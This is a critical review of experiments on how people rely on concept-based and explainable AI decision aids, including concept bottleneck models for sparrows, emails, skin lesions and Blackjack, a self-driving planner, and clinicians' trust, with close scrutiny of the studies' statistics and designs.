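Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested 705 online participants in two experiments. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 judged whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow.

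When two of the researchers labeled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% of the labels for the birds and 74% for the emails. Few people know these sparrows, but anyone can look for a striped chest. Whether an email has an "operational tone" is partly a matter of opinion, even though most people are used to judging emails.

Each model used six concepts, three that pointed to each class. Participants had one of four levels of support:

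- no AI
- the model's answer only
- the answer and the six concepts, with blue boxes for those the model had detected and gray boxes for the others
- the same display with boxes they could click to switch a concept on or off, which updated the model's answer

Each participant classified ten items and gave their own final answer, so those with AI support could also overrule the model directly. The model was right about eight of the ten. Participants didn't find out whether their answers were right, but the five most accurate people in each group earned a £5 bonus.

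| Items | No AI | Answer only | Fixed concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| All sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Sparrows the model got right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| Sparrows the model got wrong | about 69% | about 55% | about 50% | 60% |

(The approximate figures follow from the two rows above them, since the model got a fifth of the sparrows wrong. Rounding could shift them by a few points.)

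With emails, all three kinds of AI support improved accuracy, with no significant differences between them. With sparrows, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people without AI, while people who saw only the answer did not. But in the direct comparison, neither kind of concept display did significantly better than the answer alone. The averages of 82% and 83% are also only slightly above the 80% that anyone could have scored by copying the model.

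The last two rows separate good reliance on the AI from bad. AI support helped people with the sparrows that the model classified correctly. On the sparrows it misclassified, all three groups with AI support scored lower than people working alone, which would be consistent with over-reliance. But these differences weren't statistically significant, and the researchers had only four misclassified photographs to draw from.

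Fixed concepts helped people resist the model's mistakes about emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. Editable concepts didn't help significantly more than the answer alone. Fixed concepts don't seem to have helped people resist the model's mistakes about sparrows, so the email result may depend on the task or on the six misclassified emails in the pool.

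### The people who used the controls

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 for emails and 30 of 86 for sparrows). The others mostly used the controls as intended. Including those who made no edits, people changed 33% of the sparrow concepts that the model had wrong and only 5% of those it had right. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. Even for sparrows, about two-thirds of the wrong concepts stayed wrong, whereas a simulated intervention can correct them all.

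Participants classified 88% of sparrows correctly when they had changed at least one concept, compared with 79% when they hadn't. For emails, accuracy was about the same, at 82% with changes and 83% without.

Bogani and colleagues explain the difference by the tasks. Sparrows are unfamiliar, so people have more reason to use the model, and their features are easier to check. The models themselves suggest another reason. On its full test set, the email model was 92.3% accurate with its own concept predictions and about 93% accurate with the true concept labels, so even perfect corrections would hardly have improved it. The sparrow model went from 81.4% to 100%. (That ceiling is generous. The researchers chose six concepts whose labels differ between the two species, so any one true label gives away the answer.)

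When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never edited a concept, average accuracy with editable concepts rose from 83% to 86% for sparrows. This was higher than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the answer, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). Leaving these people out made no such difference for emails.

The 86% is hard to interpret because of self-selection. People who click on the boxes may be more motivated or observant, and might have done better with any display. The group that saw only the answer still included its least motivated members, because that display gave no way to identify them. Bogani and colleagues reply that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because excluding the same kind of people made no comparable difference for emails. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since extra effort may help more when the task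 is to look for stripes.

A comparison within the same people is more persuasive. Among those who edited at least once, accuracy was still significantly higher on the sparrows for which they had changed a concept, after accounting for differences between people and between photographs. Differences in motivation between people can't explain this. But participants chose when to edit, and may have edited the birds whose features they could identify most easily. An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning which birds people edit.

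Editing may have helped people mainly by making them more willing to accept the model's correct answers, although Bogani and colleagues attribute the improvement from 83% to 86% mainly to greater resistance to the model's mistakes. Accuracy rose more on the sparrows that the model got wrong (from 60% to 65%) than on those it got right (from 89% to 91%). But the model got four times as many right as wrong, so the sparrows it got right contributed about 1.6 points to the overall gain and the others only 1 point. On the sparrows that the model got right, but not on the others, people who edited were significantly more accurate than people who saw only the answer.

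The researchers also excluded 209 of the 551 people in the sparrow experiment, or 38%, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed a check, 130 were in the group without AI and only 9 were in the group with editable concepts. To fill the groups, the researchers then stopped assigning people completely at random, although the results were the same for the 400 people assigned before that. The people who remained in the group without AI were probably unusually attentive, so the experiment may understate how much the AI helped.

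### Trust after finding mistakes

After the task, everyone with AI support rated eight statements about the system, such as "I am wary of the system", on a seven-point scale. Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups in either experiment.

When the researchers left out the people who had never edited a concept, ratings did differ for one statement, "The system can perform the task better than a novice human user." For emails, the median rating was 3.5 with editable concepts and 4 with the answer alone. For sparrows, the medians were 4 and 5. Bogani and colleagues suggest that inaccurate concepts may have reduced trust in the model's abilities. Self-selection is a problem here too, because people who already doubt a system have more reason to check its concepts. The difference is also small and affects only one of eight statements, although it appeared in both experiments.

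The statement was true, since the model was right about 80% of the items, compared with 76% of emails and 73% of sparrows for people without AI. If editing caused the lower ratings, it made people's opinion of the system slightly less accurate, even though their answers improved or stayed the same.

Wrongly detected concepts may also lead people to reject correct answers. In an exploratory analysis, Bogani and colleagues looked at sparrows that the model classified correctly with at most two wrong concepts. As the number of wrong concepts increased, people seemed more likely to reject the right answer if the concepts were fixed, but not if they were editable. The difference between these two trends was significant (p = 0.042), but neither trend was significant on its own. A plausible explanation is that a visible mistake makes the answer look unreliable, unless the user can correct the mistake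 and see that the answer stays the same.

### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) was the first study of how people work with concept bottleneck models on shared tasks. Its participants were 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology, and 104 other people, mostly university staff and students.

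Each member of the dermatology group diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model predicted 22 clinical concepts and was right about 70% of these photographs. All 12 experts could change the concepts with sliders, and half of them also had saliency maps.

The lay participants played 15 games of Blackjack, the first without AI. For each move, the model suggested whether to take a card, stop or surrender, using concepts such as the total of the player's cards. Half the players had a model that was 98.9% accurate on test images. The others had one that was 81.3% accurate, because the researchers had trained it on a deck in which the aces and sevens looked different. (A later passage of the paper gives 99.8% and 96.4%, but these are the accuracies of the models' concepts.)

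The table shows how often players chose the best move according to a standard strategy guide. Each combination of model and display had 13 players, and the table separates those who used their sliders from those who had sliders but didn't.

| Display | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| With sliders, not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
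| With sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| With sliders and saliency maps, not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| With sliders and saliency maps, used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Players who saw concepts were significantly more accurate than players who saw only a move (p = 0.042). Among players given the inaccurate model, those who used the sliders played better, but the overall effect of using them was not significant. Experts who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, about the same as those who didn't (78.0%).

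Interventions often made the concepts more accurate. For the skin model and the inaccurate Blackjack model, the concept values after people's changes were mostly at least as good as the original ones. But the models' answers seldom improved, except for those of the inaccurate Blackjack model, which stayed as accurate or became more so.

Furby and colleagues conclude that people and models rely on different concepts. If a doctor corrects a sign that has little weight in the model, the diagnosis won't change. Only 14 of the experts' 93 interventions and 29 of the players' 243 changed the model's answer. Leakage could also help explain why the answers seldom improved.

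Many interventions were not attempts to correct anything. Furby and colleagues counted a change as a correction if the person moved a slider once, to nearly 0 or 1. By this definition, 48 of the experts' 93 interventions and 83 of the players' 243 were corrections. The rest were partial or repeated changes, apparently made to see how the model would respond. People also moved many sliders back afterwards. A simulated intervention always aims for the true value, so it can't show how much real users explore in this way.

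Bogani and colleagues criticize these experiments. Groups of 13 are small, and Blackjack is not a typical use of a concept bottleneck model. Continuous sliders are confusing for concepts that are either true or false, such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten. The Blackjack experiment had no group without AI, and the dermatology experiment also lacked groups that saw only the answer or only fixed concepts, so it can't separate the effects of the AI, the concepts and the sliders.

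These criticisms are fair, although each Blackjack player did play one game without AI and chose the best move 74.4% of the time. That game is a weak baseline because it always came first, and players may have improved with practice.

### When agreement stands in for trust

Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often people's answers agreed with the model's. Interventions were associated with less agreement among the experts and more among the Blackjack players.

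The experts diagnosed 120 photographs in total and changed concepts on 32 of them. They agreed with the model's original answer on 65.6% of those 32, compared with 81.8% of the other 88. Since the model was right 70% of the time, Furby and colleagues conclude that interventions helped experts calibrate their trust, while those who didn't intervene trusted the model too much.

The figures don't establish this. An expert can agree with a model as often as it is right and still, like Cara, follow it in the wrong cases. Better-calibrated reliance would also have made the experts who intervened more accurate than the others, but their accuracy was about the same. And disagreement may have caused the interventions instead of the other way round, since a dermatologist who disagrees with a diagnosis has more reason to use the sliders.

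Furby and colleagues also report that the experts' agreement with the model rose to 78.1% after interventions. An expert counted as agreeing if their diagnosis matched any answer the model gave, before or after the changes. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, an expert who made the model switch from one to the other always counted as agreeing. Agreement with the model's final answer was still 65.6%.

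The Blackjack players agreed with the model's original suggestion 76.7% of the time and with its final suggestion 83.3% of the time. The increase was statistically significant, but players intervened on only about 60 moves, so it amounts to about four moves. The final suggestion also depended on how the player had set the concept sliders, so a player could adjust them until the model suggested the move they preferred. Agreeing with that suggestion doesn't mean the player has come to trust the model.

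Furby and colleagues warn that interventions can lead lay users to trust a model too much, because agreement with the model rose without a matching rise in accuracy. But under-reliance was the larger problem. Players agreed with the accurate model only 80% of the time, although it was right on 98.9% of test images, and most would have played better by copying it. The accuracy figures also cover all of a player's moves, while players with the accurate model intervened on only about 20 moves in total, so any effect on those moves would barely change the figures.

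### Predicting a self-driving car

A person who can't edit a model may still benefit from seeing its concepts. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) tested this with a planner, the part of a self-driving car that chooses its path. A mental model is a person's idea of how a system works.

Their planner scores 146 possible paths and takes the highest-scoring one. The researchers converted it into a kind of post-hoc concept bottleneck model, called CW-Net, and trained the new layers to choose the same paths as the original planner. CW-Net drove almost exactly as well as the original in simulation. A dashboard showed the driver the probability of concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle".

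The concepts were not very accurate. Average precision was 23%, so most detections were wrong. Kenny and colleagues argue that poor concepts can still be useful because they show what the planner has failed to learn. Three events on a private test track illustrate this:

- The car kept stopping near a passenger drop-off zone, and the driver thought the zone was the reason. The display showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car farther from some parked vehicles, it drove on.
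- The car stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. The researchers removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place again.
- The car stopped safely for a cyclist, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. Over several tests, the driver became more cautious and switched to self-driving at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the planner received no information about cyclists, and that a backup system had been braking.

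The driver's response to the cyclist is an example of calibrated reliance, since the planner's apparent success had been misleading. However, the example comes from a small number of informal tests. In the drop-off example, the researchers used a different version in which the concepts ran alongside the planner without affecting it, so the reading could suggest why the car stopped but played no part in the decision.

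Nobody could edit a concept. The driver could override the car only by taking control or moving it elsewhere, and participants in the follow-up studies just watched recordings.

In the first follow-up, 9 drivers and engineers from the self-driving company Motional and 30 other people watched replays of the three events. They chose between two explanations of what the car had done and predicted what it would do if something in the scene changed. Then they watched again with the concepts displayed and answered the same questions. Of the 9 experts, 8 improved their choice of explanation, as did 27 of the 30 others, either by switching to the right one or by becoming more confident in it. People who improved on this question also tended to make better predictions. No control group watched twice without the concepts, so the second viewing may account for part of the improvement.

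In the second follow-up, 51 people saw concepts, while a control group of 48 saw the car's speed and steering. Both groups answered questions about what the car was detecting, why it was behaving as it did and what it would do next. In surprising situations, the concepts improved the answers by 1.29, 1.00 and 0.61 standard deviations, respectively. Some of the first gain is to be expected, because the display shows what the planner detects. The improvement in prediction is smaller but is better evidence of understanding.

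In ordinary situations, the people who saw concepts scored 0.51 standard deviations lower on why the car behaved as it did. Kenny and colleagues report that the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. But with groups of this size, the p-value before correction would be about 0.01, so a harmful effect in routine driving remains possible.

The recordings also came from public roads in Las Vegas, where a person drove for safety while the planner ran in the background. The researchers picked moments when the driver happened to behave as the planner had on the track. The concepts therefore did not cause the behavior that participants were trying to explain.

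### Feedback that changed nothing

Someone who corrects a system many times may come to see it differently, whether or not the corrections work. To isolate this effect, Honeycutt and colleagues let people give feedback to systems that never changed and were right 80% of the time.

In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 images in which a system had supposedly marked human faces. Some said only whether each result was right, while others also added or deleted the boxes around faces. The researchers told half the participants that the system would learn from their feedback between rounds, and added a 45-second pause to make this believable.

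According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. In the results of this experiment, however, correcting the boxes had no significant effect on trust, and its effect on perceived accuracy fell just short of significance. Correcting the boxes did affect how people thought the system had changed, with those who made corrections perceiving a larger decline than the others. Telling people that the system was learning made no difference. An earlier experiment by the same researchers in 2020 did find lower trust and perceived accuracy, and the new analysis reuses part of its data.

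The second and third experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a system that classified passages as coming from a history or computer science textbook and highlighted the five words that contributed most to each answer. One group gave no feedback, another corrected the answers and rated the words, and a third could also choose better words. Neither kind of feedback affected people's trust in the system or how accurate they thought it was.

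In all three experiments, people thought the system was changing when it wasn't. They rated the face detector as less accurate in the last round than in the first, and the text classifier as more accurate. In the third experiment, the order of the passages varied and ratings still rose, so the order doesn't explain the increase.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the kind of feedback matters. A missed face is clearly a mistake, so correcting it draws attention to the system's failures. Which words best identify a history book is partly a matter of opinion, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the system one's own way of thinking. This explanation is plausible but untested. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity directly, and the tasks differed in other ways too. For example, only the text system gave reasons for its answers.

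Users' impressions are a poor test of whether retraining a network from their corrections worked. These participants thought a classifier had improved when it hadn't changed. The experiments also don't show how people react to real changes, because nobody's feedback affected the classifier.

### Trust and reliance among doctors

Doctors are among the people most likely to use these systems for serious decisions, but most research on doctors concerns explanations that aren't based on concepts or rules, such as saliency maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, and that diagnostic performance was better in 23 of 34 studies. These are separate counts, so they don't show whether trust increased in the systems that deserved it.

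*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In 3 of those 11, clinicians still sometimes relied on the AI too much or used it to confirm what they already believed, particularly when an explanation was very reassuring or time was short.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* is a later version of the review that found only five studies measuring all three outcomes. It reports that clinicians who trust AI more are consistently more likely to accept its advice. More experienced clinicians tend to trust it less, which seems appropriate because they have less to gain from it. But individual clinicians often couldn't tell right advice from wrong, and their performance fell substantially when the advice was wrong. So a group's average level of trust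 can be sensible even when its members follow the AI in the wrong cases.

HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports on an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which explanations written by a language model increased people's confidence even when the model was wrong. Clinicians resisted wrong advice better than other participants and did best when they saw only the model's prediction. People also relied on the AI more if they saw an explanation before forming their own opinion, which suggests asking users to commit to an initial diagnosis first.

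That design would also help researchers measure reliance on the model. In Bogani and colleagues' experiments, people saw the bird and the model's answer together, so someone who agreed with the model may have relied on it or may have recognized the bird independently. If participants answered before seeing the model's answer and again after editing the model's concepts, researchers could count how often each step corrected a wrong answer and how often it made a right answer wrong.
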